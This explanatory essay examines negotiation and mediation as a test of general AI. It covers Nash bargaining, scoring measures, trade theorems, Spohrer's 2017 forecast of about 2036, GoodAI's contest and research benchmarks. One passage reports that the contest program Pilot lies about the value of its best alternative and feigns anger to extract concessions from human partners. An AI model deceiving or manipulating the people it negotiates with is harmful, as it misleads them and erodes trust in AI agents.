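# Negotiation and mediation as a test of general AI, and the forecast that dated it to about 2036

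## What negotiation and mediation are, and how an outcome is scored

In a negotiation, parties with partly opposed interests try to reach an agreement that each of them may refuse. In 2017 Jim Spohrer of IBM drew up a one-page roadmap estimating when artificial intelligence might match people at a series of skills. He put negotiation in the last column, at about 2036, beside general AI. Service Science's *AI Headlines*, a blog post in which he listed the same dates, gives the two a single label, "Coach & Mediator". The roadmap is one man's estimate and is little known. Pairing negotiation with general AI assumes that skill at negotiating goes with general ability, and that somebody could tell when a machine had reached the human level.

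Mediation is help with a negotiation from a third party who has no power to impose a settlement, so a mediator gets an outcome only if both sides agree. An arbitrator, by contrast, hears the parties' cases and decides, and can therefore always produce an outcome.

General AI means, roughly, a system that can do most intellectual tasks people can do, including tasks it wasn't built for. Definitions vary. AI Impacts describes a survey from about the time of the roadmap that asked AI experts about "high-level machine intelligence": unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker, complains that such forecasts rarely define the capability precisely, and offers narrower ones. One is a forecast of when a machine with a month's training will perform as well as a worker at the 90th percentile in each of a few occupations, including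 negotiation. A machine could pass that test for negotiation and still be far from doing every task.

A milestone forecast is a claim that a named capability will arrive by or around a stated date. Judging one requires resolution criteria, which are rules set in advance for what counts as the event and who decides. The criteria often refer to a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule that lets researchers compare systems. Negotiation makes an awkward benchmark because people can dispute the scoring rule.

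### Utility, limits and the room for a deal

Scoring an outcome starts with a number for how much it is worth to one party, which economists call utility. *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the classic treatment by the mathematician John Nash, sets out conditions under which such a number exists. Roughly, a person must be able to rank any two prospects, including gambles, and rank them consistently. Utility has no natural unit or zero point, so multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten, or adding five to each, doesn't change the preferences they describe. Nash used this freedom to set the utility of no deal at zero for both sides, so any positive number is a gain over walking away.

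A party's best alternative to a deal is what it will do if the talks fail, such as sell to someone else, keep the old supplier or go to court. The utility of that alternative is the party's reservation value, the least it should accept. When price is the only issue, this limit is the lowest price a seller will take or the highest a buyer will pay. If the buyer's limit is above the seller's, the prices in between are the zone of possible agreement. If it is below, no price can leave both better off, and the right result is no deal.

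In distributive bargaining, the parties divide a fixed amount, so one side's gain is the other's loss. Haggling over a single price is the standard case. Integrative bargaining involves several issues that matter differently to the two sides, so each can give way where it cares less. *Let's Negotiate! A Survey of Negotiation Dialogue Systems* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) sorts the field's collections of practice dialogues into these two types. The distributive dialogues include buyers and sellers haggling over a listed item, and the integrative ones include campers with different needs dividing up food, water and firewood. Most real negotiations have some of each type.

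### One sale, closed two ways

Suppose a seller values a sale at the price minus 80, and loses 10 if delivery is fast. The buyer values the purchase at 120 minus the price, and gains 25 if delivery is fast. If they don't agree, each gets 0.

They settle on slow delivery at a price of 100. Each side gains 20, so the joint value, the sum of the two gains, is 40. This looks like a good outcome because both sides are better off and they split the gain evenly.

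But neither of them asked about delivery. Fast delivery costs the seller 10 and is worth 25 to the buyer, so it would add 15 to the amount they share. With fast delivery and a price of 117.5, the seller gets 117.5 − 80 − 10 = 27.5 and the buyer gets 120 − 117.5 + 25 = 27.5, for a joint value of 55. Both outcomes count as a deal, but the one with slow delivery captures only 40 of a possible 55, or 73%.

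A deal is Pareto-efficient if no other deal would make one party better off without making the other worse off. Slow delivery at 100 is inefficient, since fast delivery at any price between 110 and 125 gives both sides more than 20. Every other slow deal is also inefficient, because switching to fast delivery and raising the price by 10 would leave the seller equally well off and the buyer 15 better off. Every fast deal at a price from 90 to 145 is efficient, including one at 140, which leaves the seller with 50 and the buyer with 5. Efficiency therefore rules out slow delivery but doesn't determine how the parties should divide the gain.

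To decide how to divide the gains, Nash proposed multiplying the two sides' gains and choosing the deal with the largest product. Slow delivery at 100 has a Nash product of 20 × 20 = 400. Fast delivery at 117.5 has 27.5 × 27.5 = 756.25, the highest available. The lopsided fast deal at 140 has 50 × 5 = 250, less than the inefficient slow deal.

Multiplication may seem an arbitrary choice. Nash derived it from conditions that he thought any reasonable solution should meet:

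- The parties do not settle on a deal if another would give both of them more.
- If the two positions are mirror images of each other, the parties gain equally.
- If the parties would choose some deal from a wide set of options, they still choose it after losing options they would not have picked.
- Changing the unit of one party's utility does not change the deal.

He proves this by rescaling the utilities so that the deal with the largest product gives each side exactly 1. No available deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because some mixture of it with the first deal would have a product above 1. All the options therefore fit inside a symmetrical square with one edge on the line where the gains sum to 2. If every point in the square were available, the conditions on efficiency and symmetry would leave only the point where each side gets 1. By the condition on lost options,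 removing the extra points does not change the choice.

When the parties can exchange money, the rule simplifies to choosing the arrangement with the largest joint value and setting a price that splits the profit equally. In the example, the product of the two sides' gains from fast delivery is (price − 90) × (145 − price), which peaks midway between the two limits, at 117.5. The formula can also be used to calculate how much a good alternative is worth. If another customer offers the seller 95 for slow delivery, his reservation value rises from 0 to 15, and the lowest price he should take for fast delivery rises from 90 to 105. The Nash price then rises by 7.5 to 125, so he gains from the outside offer without accepting it.

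Without money, the deal with the largest product of gains may not be the one with the largest sum. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter small goods. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60 and a sum of 17. If Bill had kept the ball, which he values more than Jack does, the gains would have been 14 and 4, with a higher sum of 18 but a lower product of 56. The sum means little here, however, because the units of utility are arbitrary. Adding Bill's gains to Jack's makes sense only if something such as money puts them on a common scale, and any benchmark that reports joint value relies on such a scale.

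Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed an alternative to Nash's rule. They replaced his conditions with a different set of four and again found a unique solution, in which each side gets the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Both rules give 117.5 for the sale with delivery, but they can give different answers for less symmetrical problems. When they do, using the Nash product in a benchmark means choosing one definition of fairness over another.

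### Four scores, four winners

Researchers score negotiators in many ways. Zhan and colleagues list measures including how often the parties agree, each side's utility, the gap between the two utilities, the share of agreed deals that are Pareto-optimal, and human customers' satisfaction ratings. Researchers differ mainly over which of four kinds of score to use: deal rate (the share of negotiations that end in agreement), claimed value (what one party secures for itself), joint value, and the other side's satisfaction.

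These can rank the same people in different orders. For example, four hypothetical sellers each meet the example buyer ten times. The quick closer agrees to slow delivery at 100 every time. The hard bargainer holds out for fast delivery at 140, and the buyer walks away four times. The problem-solver agrees on fast delivery at 117.5 but runs out of time once. The pleaser also discovers fast delivery but sells it for 100, and talks so long that two meetings end without a deal. The averages count a failed negotiation as zero.

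| Seller | Deal rate | Seller's average gain | Average joint value | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick closer | 100% | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| Hard bargainer | 60% | 30 | 33 | 3 |
| Problem-solver | 90% | 24.75 | 49.5 | 24.75 |
| Pleaser | 80% | 8 | 44 | 36 |

A different negotiator does best in each column, and the quick closer does best on the measure that is easiest to collect. An employer who pays on commission would hire the hard bargainer. A marketplace operator, who cares about total gains, would prefer the problem-solver, and a buyer would go back to the pleaser.

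The last column is only a stand-in for satisfaction, which is a feeling and may not match the buyer's gain. A buyer who pays 117.5 for fast delivery is 7.5 better off than one who pays 100 for slow, but may remember mainly the higher price. *Let's Negotiate! A Survey of Negotiation Dialogue Systems* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the survey, treats satisfaction with the outcome and opinion of the partner as two separate subjective goals. Both matter when the parties will meet again, and the only way to measure either is to ask the parties themselves.

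Deal rate is the weakest of the four on its own. A careless seller earns full marks for signing at a loss when no zone of possible agreement exists, and the measure stops separating negotiators once nearly all of them can close. Current language models (AI systems trained on text that produce text) have reached that point on at least one benchmark. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, found that ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro closed 99.9% of the feasible deals and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 closed 99.3%, but Doubao took 52% of the available value in the deals it closed, while Claude took 70%. Because the test covers only a single price, whatever Claude gained, the simulated counterpart lost. The test therefore measures only claiming, and not whether a negotiator would think to raise other issues such as delivery.

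A mediator has no stake in the deal and so can't be scored on claimed value. The remaining measures are the settlement rate, the joint value of the agreement, how evenly the parties share that value, and what they think of the process afterwards. If settlement rate were the only measure, a mediator who pushed weak parties into bad settlements would score well.

### Why a perfect score may be out of reach

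The sale with delivery is easy to analyse because all the numbers are given. Nash's model similarly assumes that each party has full knowledge of the other's tastes. Real negotiators hide their limits to get better terms. For example, a buyer who would pay 70 does better if the seller believes the limit is 60.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that when a buyer and a seller each have a private valuation, no voluntary and self-financing procedure always secures every worthwhile trade. "Voluntary" means that neither side expects to lose by taking part, whatever its valuation, and "self-financing" means that no outsider adds money. The theorem covers the sale of one object at a price. It assumes that both parties are risk-neutral and that their valuations are independent and come from overlapping intervals in which every value is possible.

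A procedure that always finds the worthwhile trades must get both parties to reveal what the object is worth to them, and each will do so only if honesty leaves them at least as well off as misstating that value. Myerson and Satterthwaite added up what the parties must receive to be honest and found that it always exceeds the gains from the trades.

In their worked case, each side's valuation is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. The best possible procedure then completes a sale only when the buyer values the object at least 25 more than the seller does. One way to achieve this is for both sides to name a price at the same moment and trade at the average if the buyer's is higher. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its own strategy, a seller whose true value is 50 asks for about 58, and a buyer whose true value is 70 offers 55. They don't trade, although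 a sale would have created 20 of value and neither made a mistake. Under the 25-point rule, ideal play closes only about 56% of the worthwhile trades but captures about 84% of the joint value, because the lost trades are the small ones. Completing the rest would take an outside subsidy averaging about 17 per negotiation, which is as much as the two sides together would gain on average if every worthwhile trade closed.

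Under the theorem's assumptions, no change to the bargaining rules can recover all the lost trades. Any procedure, whatever offers, bluffs and speeches it involves, has an equivalent in which both parties report their valuations in confidence to a broker, who then plays out their strategies for them. Anyone who could gain by lying to the broker could have gained by playing differently in the original negotiation. The theorem therefore covers every procedure, including mediation, and even a perfectly skilled mediator with no money to contribute faces the same limit.

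The theorem depends on its assumptions. Myerson and Satterthwaite give a case where it fails. If the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, with equal chances, a fixed price of 2 allows every worthwhile trade. Garratt and Pycia, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, show that efficient trade becomes possible when the parties dislike risk strongly enough, or when their wealth affects their choices enough, and they argue that realistic figures can meet the condition. The theorem also assumes that both parties play their best strategies. People who tell each other the truth can do better than its limit, at some risk to themselves.

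The practical difficulty in grading a machine is deciding what counts as a perfect score. If a perfect score requires making every worthwhile trade, even an ideal negotiator may fall short, and a gap of 16% in joint value could reflect hidden information rather than poor skill. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by having models bargain with a programmed counterpart. Because the researchers know its rules, they can calculate optimal play and report each model's result as a share of it. The best model reached about 77%. The researchers note that their reference is optimal only for their simulator, so the missing 23% does not measure the distance from the best human negotiators.

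## The 2017 roadmap and its 2036 column

Spohrer's roadmap is a single slide titled "AI Progress on Open Leaderboards - Benchmark Roadmap". A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by their scores on a shared benchmark. The slide is a grid of eight columns, spaced three years apart from 2015 to 2036, and each column lists three skills in which AI was expected to reach human level around that year. Spohrer sorts the skills into four groups: perceive world, develop cognition, build relationships and fill roles. Machines are supposed to learn to see and hear first, then to think, then to deal with people, and finally to do jobs among them.

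The roadmap's last column, for 2036, is "Coach and Mediator", and its three skills are institutions, values and negotiation. Spohrer lists tests in the slide's notes. For this column he names the General AI Challenge, a prize contest that the Prague company GoodAI opened in 2017, although general AI is not one of the three skills. For negotiation he cites the call for papers of AT2017, an academic conference on Agreement Technologies. He gives no test for institutions.

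### The ladder from tool to mediator

Coach and mediator are the top two rungs of a ladder that Spohrer uses in much of his work: tool, assistant, collaborator, coach, mediator. In *Service System Evolution in the Era of AI*, a post on service-science.info, he describes the climb as a progression in capabilities and in trust, which the system has to earn. He equates capabilities with models, the internal pictures of things that a system uses to predict and plan.

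A table accompanying the ladder lists which of four kinds of model each rung needs. These are models of the task and the world, of the system itself, of the user, and of institutions. Suppose the seller in the delivery example hands the sale over to a machine. The machine needs models of what fast delivery costs (task and world), roughly how reliable its own estimates are (itself), this seller's preference for giving up a little money over losing a regular customer (user), and whether a promise of fast delivery is legally binding (institutions). The table has no separate category for a model of the other side, which every negotiator needs and whose limit is usually hidden, though this could go under "world".

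The ladder is mostly about machines that help people rather than replace them. Rouse and Spohrer (2018) discuss this choice between augmenting human intelligence and automating it. They outline what a system must be able to do to augment a person and propose an overall architecture for it, including a way to explain the results of deep learning to the people who have to act on them. (Deep learning trains large networks of simple units on data, and the reasons for its outputs are hard to trace.) Their three case studies are driverless cars, medical diagnosis and insurance underwriting, not negotiation. They also sort the prospects into what is possible now, what will surely be possible soon, and what is unlikely ever to be possible. The roadmap lists every skill under a year, so it puts none in that last category.

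Trust makes the top level harder to date than the others. Spohrer compares cognitive mediators to the doctor, lawyer or spouse whom a person already trusts to make certain decisions for them, and he expects that people will someday trust their mediators in the same way. Today, he says, the final authority in every organisation is a person, such as the chief executive of a business or the president of a country. He thinks this could change for machines as it does for other beings with some cognitive ability. When enough of them are capable enough, a society or a business may give them rights and responsibilities, and can then use rewards and punishments to hold each one accountable.

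A mediator that makes decisions for people needs permission as well as skill, but the roadmap's axis covers only skill. A machine could bargain as well as a good lawyer and still have no authority to sign anything for its client. People may also let a machine decide for them, even if it is worse at it than they are, because it is cheap and always available. A survey of how many people let software negotiate for them would therefore be weak evidence for or against human-level ability.

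### A personal go-between and a neutral third party

Spohrer mostly uses "mediator" to mean something that works for one person and stands between that person and a complicated world, rather than the usual neutral person who helps others settle a dispute. In a 2015 post on service-science.info, he predicted that by 2035 people would realise that their "cognitive mediators" knew them in many ways better than they knew themselves, and that everyone would be able to afford an outstanding executive assistant and personal coach. The mediator has the same role in the post and in his later ladder, but the post uses the term loosely to cover tools, assistants, collaborators and coaches as well, while the ladder makes the mediator a separate rung.

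If two neighbours quarrel over the cost of a fence, Spohrer's kind of mediator gives each of them a machine, and the two machines negotiate. The ordinary kind is a single machine that listens to both neighbours and suggests terms they can accept or refuse. These two jobs should be scored differently. A neutral mediator has no owner and no share of its own to be scored on, and a large part of its work is enlarging the total to be shared. A personal go-between should get a good share for its owner and make the decisions its owner would have wanted, so it would be doing its job badly if it gave away most of that share to enlarge the total.

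Negotiation fits the personal go-between better, since someone who acts for one side has to bargain with the other. Evidence about neutral mediation is only indirectly relevant to the 2036 column. An AI that helps strangers find common ground has shown that it understands what several people want, which a personal mediator also needs to do. But helping them doesn't show that it can hold out for a better price or keep its client's limit secret from a counterpart trying to discover it.

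### What the General AI Challenge tested

GoodAI opened the contest on 15 February 2017. Marek Rosa, who had made his money in computer games and funded GoodAI himself, set aside $5 million for prizes over the coming years, including $50,000 for a six-month "warm-up" round. *First round of General AI Challenge just launched* (Rosa, 2017) described the contest as one of many stepping stones towards general AI, which his company wanted to develop as fast as possible.

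That round was about gradual learning, the ability to use old skills to pick up new ones faster. Quartz's *There's $5 million in prize money to build Facebook's vision* explained at the launch that GoodAI would judge the programs on problems they had never seen, rather than on familiar tasks, using a test platform from a team at Facebook.

In *General AI Challenge Round One*, Feyereisl, Nikl and colleagues (2017) give the exact rules. The program, or agent, exchanges a stream of data with a simulated environment and receives a reward of 1 for a right response and −1 for a wrong one. It solves an instance of a task by collecting a required number of positive rewards without a negative one in between. The instance counts as a success if the agent solves it within a step limit. After that limit, the agent can keep exploring until it reaches a second, final limit. After enough successes in a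 row on fresh instances, it moves to the next task. The winner is the agent that finishes the whole series of tasks, or curriculum, in the fewest steps, within 24 hours on fixed hardware.

Two further conditions are meant to show that the agent is really building on what it knows:

- An agent that has already learned tasks one and two must solve task three in fewer steps than the same agent would need without them.
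- After it has learned task three, it must still be able to solve task two about as quickly as before, to within a constant factor.

For example, the agent meets the first condition if it needs 10,000 steps to learn task three from scratch but 4,000 after learning the first two tasks. Feyereisl and colleagues admit that this reduction doesn't guarantee gradual learning, but they accept it as sufficient evidence. The second condition rules out catastrophic forgetting, a common fault in which a network loses an old skill when it learns a new one.

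The tasks were tiny. The harder ones involved simple grammars, such as deciding whether a string of characters belonged to a given artificial language, and the easier ones supplied the background knowledge for those. The agents didn't need to process natural language. Some people still found the tasks hard. Frank Buss, a programmer who commented under Rosa's post, tried the simplest one, in which the player has to find which character from a random alphabet of ten the environment accepts as the answer. He couldn't do it until he looked at the code. Martin Poliak of GoodAI replied that some of the company's human testers had also failed the first tasks, though every task had been solved by somebody.

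GoodAI's *Gradual learning* reports 13 submissions, eight of which included a working agent. No agent finished the evaluation tasks. The best came close to completing 25% of them, and some spent their whole 24 hours on the first. GoodAI had added a scrambler to the secret evaluation set to encourage general solutions, which also made the tasks considerably harder, so the 25% partly reflects a late change in difficulty. The company kept the $30,000 it had reserved for successful agents. A further $20,000 was for the most promising ideas, but the jury chose no winner and divided the $7,000 second prize among four finalists: a former astronaut, a software engineer, a physicist and an AI researcher.

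The second round, from January to May 2018, asked people for proposals on how to avoid a race to build AI in which developers neglect safety or keep the benefits for a few. According to GoodAI's *Round results*, the panel scored each entry from 0 to 3 on impact, feasibility, acceptance, integrity and novelty. Acceptance meant how likely the parties were to agree to the idea, and integrity included respect for the diversity of values. These criteria were the closest the contest came to the subjects of the 2036 column, but the panel used them to judge proposals written by people, not to test machines.

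GoodAI had planned to repeat the gradual-learning round in 2018, but its later summary of the project, *General AI Challenge*, lists only the two rounds, with 698 registrations from 56 countries and 72 submissions. The cash awards GoodAI lists for both rounds total at most $25,000, about 0.5% of the $5 million.

The contest has several problems as a test for the last column of the roadmap. An agent that passed the first round would have shown that it could learn small puzzles efficiently, which Rosa presented as an early step before noisier and more complex environments. He considered learned communication essential, but left it for later stages. Neither round required an agent to deal with another party who wanted something different and could refuse. A milestone for 2036 also needs a test that somebody will still be running then, or at least one that others can run again.

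Spohrer could reasonably have expected the contest to develop into something harder, because in 2017 it was new, had a large budget and aimed explicitly at general AI. But the organisers stopped before they reached anything like a coach or a mediator, so the low scores from 2017 are not evidence against the forecast, just as a win would not have been evidence for it.

### A call for papers in place of a negotiation test

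AT2017 was the fifth International Conference on Agreement Technologies, held in Évry, near Paris, on 14 and 15 December 2017. The call for papers, EasyChair's *AT 2017*, defines agreement technologies as computer systems in which autonomous software agents negotiate mutually acceptable agreements, typically on behalf of people. The field was a sensible choice because such agents are close to Spohrer's personal go-between.

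An agent in one of these systems can choose whether to keep an agreement, and ought to keep it when the agreements in force create an obligation. The organisers' list of topics therefore goes beyond bargaining. It includes trust and reputation, the adoption of norms, argumentation, "autonomic electronic institutions" and social choice, which is the study of how a group turns its members' preferences into one decision. Spohrer left the skill of institutions without a test, but he could have cited the same call there and, with some stretching, under values as well.

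But he would have gained little by it, because the call contains no test. Researchers could submit full papers of up to 15 pages or position papers of four to six, and reviewers and writers would not know each other's identities. Accepted papers would go into a published volume, and Belardinelli and Argente edited that volume, *Multi-Agent Systems and Agreement Technologies*, which covers both AT2017 and a larger conference held at the same place on the same days. Such reviewers judge whether research is original and sound. A paper can pass because it proves that a negotiating procedure is fair or explains clearly why an agent failed, and a position paper need not report a working program.

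For the negotiation milestone, the notes don't specify which cases a machine would have to negotiate, which people it would be compared with or what score it would need. Anyone checking whether a machine has reached human level at negotiation by 2036 has to choose these criteria, and the result could depend heavily on the choice, as in the earlier example where each of the four sellers came first on a different measure. The title's promise of progress on open leaderboards suggests a firmer test than the slide provides for negotiation.

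### Where the year 2036 came from

Spohrer was using a similar date before the slide. In a 2015 post, he predicted cognitive mediators by 2035, and he used the same year in talks in 2016. The post broadly sketches the future in steps of a decade or two. By 2025, it might be possible to turn a textbook instantly into a system that answers questions, and every occupation from accountant to zoologist might have cognitive assistants. By 2055, people would command a thousand "workers" each. The post doesn't list negotiation as a separate skill with its own date.

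The years on the roadmap follow from its layout, since eight columns at three-year intervals starting in 2015 have to end in 2036. With two-year intervals they would have ended in 2029, and with four-year intervals in 2043. Spohrer probably fitted his existing estimate of 2035 to the nearest column of an even grid, although starting from the spacing would have produced the same slide. Either way, it would be a remarkable coincidence if research on eight such different groups of skills really advanced at a rate of one group every three years. The order of the columns reflects his judgement more than the exact years do.

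His other reason is the falling cost of computing, which he presents on a separate slide. Cheaper computing is a good general reason to expect better AI, because researchers can train larger systems and run them for more people. But it doesn't explain why negotiation should come three years after the skills in the column before it, and Spohrer offers no calculation that leads from the price of computing to human-level negotiation. The compute slide's note, "plus or minus 10 years", applies only to the cost of computing, so it doesn't make the roadmap's forecast 2026 to 2046. Spohrer gives no range or probability for the roadmap itself.

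He prints a question on it asking which experts would be surprised if a skill arrived earlier than the date shown, and which if it arrived later. This is a sensible way to present a rough estimate, because it invites specialists to disagree and implies that 2036 is a middle guess, not a deadline. But it isn't a survey. To get evidence from the question, someone would have to put it to people who study negotiation, record their answers and report how much they varied.

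Spohrer has kept revising the slide. In the May 2021 version, the years appear to have moved back by three, which would put the last column at 2039. A shift like that delays every skill by the same amount, including those whose first date had already passed, so it can't reflect separate news about each skill. It looks more like a new starting year for the same grid. The coach and mediator were 19 years away in 2017 and, on the revised dates, still 18 years away in 2021.

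## Why negotiation is thought to need general ability

Spohrer's slide puts negotiation beside a test of general AI but gives no argument for the link. Researchers who have proposed negotiation as a challenge for AI supply most of the parts of one, though they don't put them together. In full, the argument would run:

- Negotiating draws on many abilities at once, such as language, planning, judging trust, reading emotion and working out what the other side wants.
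- The other side adapts, so a machine can't memorise the answers, and the test gets harder as machines improve.
- No narrow trick is enough to do well.
- A machine that does well therefore probably has general ability.
- Negotiation matters in business and politics, so the result has a practical meaning.

Most of these researchers were not writing about general AI. In 2015, Gratch, DeVault and colleagues recommended negotiation as a goal for people who build animated conversational characters (*Negotiation as a Challenge Problem for Virtual Humans*). In 2017, Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues asked what software still lacked before people could let it bargain for them (*When Will Negotiation Agents Be Able to Represent Us?*). In 2024, Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues used negotiation games to measure how well language models pursue a goal over a series of exchanges (*Evaluating Language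 Model Agency Through Negotiations*). All three groups call negotiation hard and useful, but none offers it as proof of general AI.

Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, come closer. They call cooperation "an attractive target for research on intelligence" and contrast a narrow cooperative intelligence, which solves a few kinds of problem and fails when conditions change, with the general kind that lets people settle private quarrels and agree on arms control. But "general" here refers to the range of cooperation problems, not to all intellectual tasks, so a machine could have this ability and still be bad at geometry. The paper on the benchmark PieArena later made an explicit claim, describing a language model's negotiating results as "AGI-level" (AGI is artificial general intelligence).

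### Many abilities in one task

Gratch and colleagues group the abilities under intelligence, language and embodiment, and illustrate them with a simple exercise in which two people divide three crates of records, two lamps and a painting from an antique shop. One person values the records most and the other the lamps, but neither knows the other's preferences. There are 24 ways to share the goods, and the total value is highest when one person takes both lamps and the other takes everything else.

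Finding that division takes a little arithmetic and a lot of inference from the other person's remarks and offers, which may be meant to mislead. In the version the researchers ran, the painting was worth a little to one player and nothing to the other. The second player could pretend to want it, then give it up in return for something valuable. Listeners in ordinary conversation can usually assume that a speaker is trying to be informative, but negotiators hedge, keep quiet and sometimes lie, so a listener also has to notice what they avoid saying. Expressions, posture and tone of voice give further clues, and a skilled negotiator controls their own.

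Untrained people did this badly. When they played each other, the player with no use for the painting got it 83% of the time, often by giving up something better, and 73% favoured giving each player the same number of objects, whatever they were worth. The figures fell to 53% and 22% when people faced an animated character. Two human operators chose the character's words and gestures, so the result doesn't show what machines could do in 2015. It suggests that matching an average person is a low standard, so it matters that Spohrer's notes don't say which people a machine has to match.

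An agent acting for somebody else also has to understand its client. As Baarslag and colleagues point out, people struggle to state their preferences, get tired of questions and change their minds over weeks or months. Their choices can reverse when the same outcome is described as a loss instead of a gain. They care about the terms, but also about losing face, whether the other side listened and how the deal affects the relationship. They also disagree about whether fair shares should be equal or based on merit or need. Adding money to a deal can make it worse. For example, many people find paying for a bodily organ repugnant at any price.

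Dafoe and colleagues add that negotiators need to be able to make believable promises. Suppose two companies would both gain from sharing research, but each would gain even more by taking the other's results and holding back its own. They may understand each other perfectly and still not cooperate, because neither trusts the other to share. A contract with a penalty for holding back can solve this, so a negotiator has to know what commitments of this kind are possible and which ones the other side will believe.

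However, this describes negotiation in its fullest form, and a test measures only the abilities that its designers include. Gratch and colleagues complain that most automated negotiators exchange complete offers in a formal notation and treat money as the only source of value. Such a program never has to interpret a hint or hide its reactions. A typed conversation adds language but not facial expressions, and a single session can't show whether anyone keeps their word afterwards. Strength in one ability can also make up for weakness in another, so a patient haggler with a firm limit may do well without understanding the other side at all.

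### Opponents that adapt

Davidson and colleagues started from two problems with fixed tests. A language model may have seen the questions in training once they are public, and outsiders can't check because companies keep their training data secret. The tests also go out of date as models improve. A negotiation unfolds differently each time, and researchers can change the payoffs or add issues. If the opponents are also language models, they improve along with the models being tested. Dafoe and colleagues similarly describe competition as a kind of curriculum, in which rivals give a learner steadily harder problems.

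But a new conversation only prevents a model from relying on memorized answers. A model trained on negotiation textbooks can still apply their standard advice, which is to open high, ask about priorities and concede on less important issues to gain on more important ones. People learn from the same books, so this isn't cheating, but it means that a good result on a standard case may come from following that advice. Testing for anything more would require cases the advice doesn't fit.

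Because opponents adapt, a model's score also depends on whom it negotiates with. When a model haggles over a single issue with a copy of itself, its average share across both roles is exactly half the value of the deals it closes, however well or badly it negotiates. Only the deal rate can vary, and even that may differ with other opponents. In Davidson and colleagues' single-issue games, Anthropic's Claude 2 reached agreement with itself 88% of the time but with other models only 55% of the time.

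Machines that practise on each other can also learn behaviour that doesn't work with people. Dafoe and colleagues note that programs trained together may develop signals that people can't interpret. They also report that self-driving cars that performed well among other self-driving cars struggled with assertive human drivers, who inch forward at junctions. A league of negotiating programs could likewise become harder every year for its members without any of them getting better at dealing with people. Dating a human-level milestone would require human opponents of known skill, who don't automatically improve when the machines do.

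### How far a shortcut can go

There is good reason to doubt that the methods that beat people at chess would work for negotiation. In a two-player game of pure conflict, some strategy guarantees at least a certain result however the opponent plays, so a program can win without understanding its opponent. But the only result a negotiator can guarantee is no deal, because the other side can always refuse. Dafoe and colleagues add that pure conflict is rare. One classification covers 144 simple two-player games, and in the overwhelming majority of them the players have some common interest.

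But negotiation has shortcuts of its own. Dafoe and colleagues discuss tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated encounters in which each side is tempted to cheat. A player using it cooperates the first time and then copies the other side's last move. This encourages cooperation, punishes cheating promptly, allows a return to good terms after a mistake, and is easy for the other side to recognize. A program can follow the rule without understanding why it works. The game theorist who chose the rule may have understood why, or nobody may have, if the rule evolved by trial and error.

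Chawla and Lucas (2020), in *Pilot*, describe negotiation as a complex skill that combines reasoning with knowledge of language and emotion. Their program, Pilot, won a 2020 contest for programs that negotiate with people, using policies they had written by hand. Pilot negotiates with the same person three times in a row. It asks about preferences before making any offer, because earlier contests showed that people tend to answer truthfully. It then opens with an offer in its own favour and gives up the items worth least to it, one at a time.

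The program's social skills are also scripted. It uses stock sentences about creating value for both sides to make its partner more cooperative, and it waits until it has learned some of the partner's preferences before asking for a favour. If the partner asks about Pilot's best alternative to a deal, the program claims that the alternative is worth 1.5 times its true value. It shows only moderate emotion in the first two negotiations to protect the relationship, but in the last it displays anger whenever the partner rejects an offer, because research had found that anger produces concessions. Chawla and Lucas took these tactics from psychology and the results of earlier contests, so Pilot didn't have to discover them. Its win doesn't suggest that it could settle a strike.

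Other simple methods have worked outside such contests. Gratch and colleagues found that techniques developed for fully automated negotiation were poor at inferring people's preferences from real dialogues, while rules of thumb did fairly well. They also found signs that a program can detect some lies by comparing what people say they want with what they offer. Baarslag and colleagues count programs that trade on financial exchanges or place last-second bids on eBay among the most self-sufficient automated negotiators. Most of these programs follow simple rules fixed in advance, and they handle real money without human intervention.

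The claim that no shortcut is enough is therefore false for many particular tests. It is more plausible that no simple set of rules would work for a house sale, a divorce and a fishing treaty without being rewritten for each. Testing this weaker claim requires cases at least as varied as these, with people who try to exploit the machine. A strategy like Pilot's, which depends on partners who tell the truth, might do much worse against such people.

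### What a good score is evidence for

A machine can match people at a task without having the general abilities they use for it, as chess showed. In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon suggested that a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual activity. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, largely by searching enormous numbers of positions. People who play chess well have to plan and concentrate, and they can use those abilities elsewhere, but Deep Blue could only play chess. Negotiation may need a wider set of abilities than chess, but a specialised system can still acquire them for one setting. Meta built Cicero, for example, to combine talk and strategy only in the board game Diplomacy.

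Davidson and colleagues' results also count against treating a negotiation score as a measure of general ability. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the most powerful model they tested and followed instructions best, but the older GPT-3.5 was the strongest negotiator overall. When haggling with other models over a single issue, GPT-3.5 took an average of 61% of the value in the deals it closed, while GPT-4 took 46%.

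This is weak evidence about current systems, since both models are now very old and the researchers could afford only about 15 runs per setting with GPT-4. The rules may also have put GPT-4 at a disadvantage, because games ended after ten rounds and it used nearly all of them when playing itself. When it did agree with a copy of itself on an issue where both sides wanted the same thing, it obtained 99% of the available value, compared with 61% for Claude 2. GPT-4 may therefore have been a good negotiator that was too slow for the format. GPT-3.5's lead also came against only four other models, so it could reflect weak opposition as much as skill. The results show that a plausible test can rank a more capable model below a less capable one, but not that general ability is useless in negotiation.

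Much of the confusion comes from treating three claims as one. The safest is that a general AI would negotiate well. If it can do most intellectual tasks that people can do, it can probably negotiate, and matching an ordinary person isn't demanding. But "most" allows exceptions, and a general system trained to be open and agreeable might give away its client's limit. A much bolder claim is that a machine that negotiates well must be a general AI, which would be true only if no specialized system could do it. The most modest claim is that negotiation is one useful test among several that researchers consider together.

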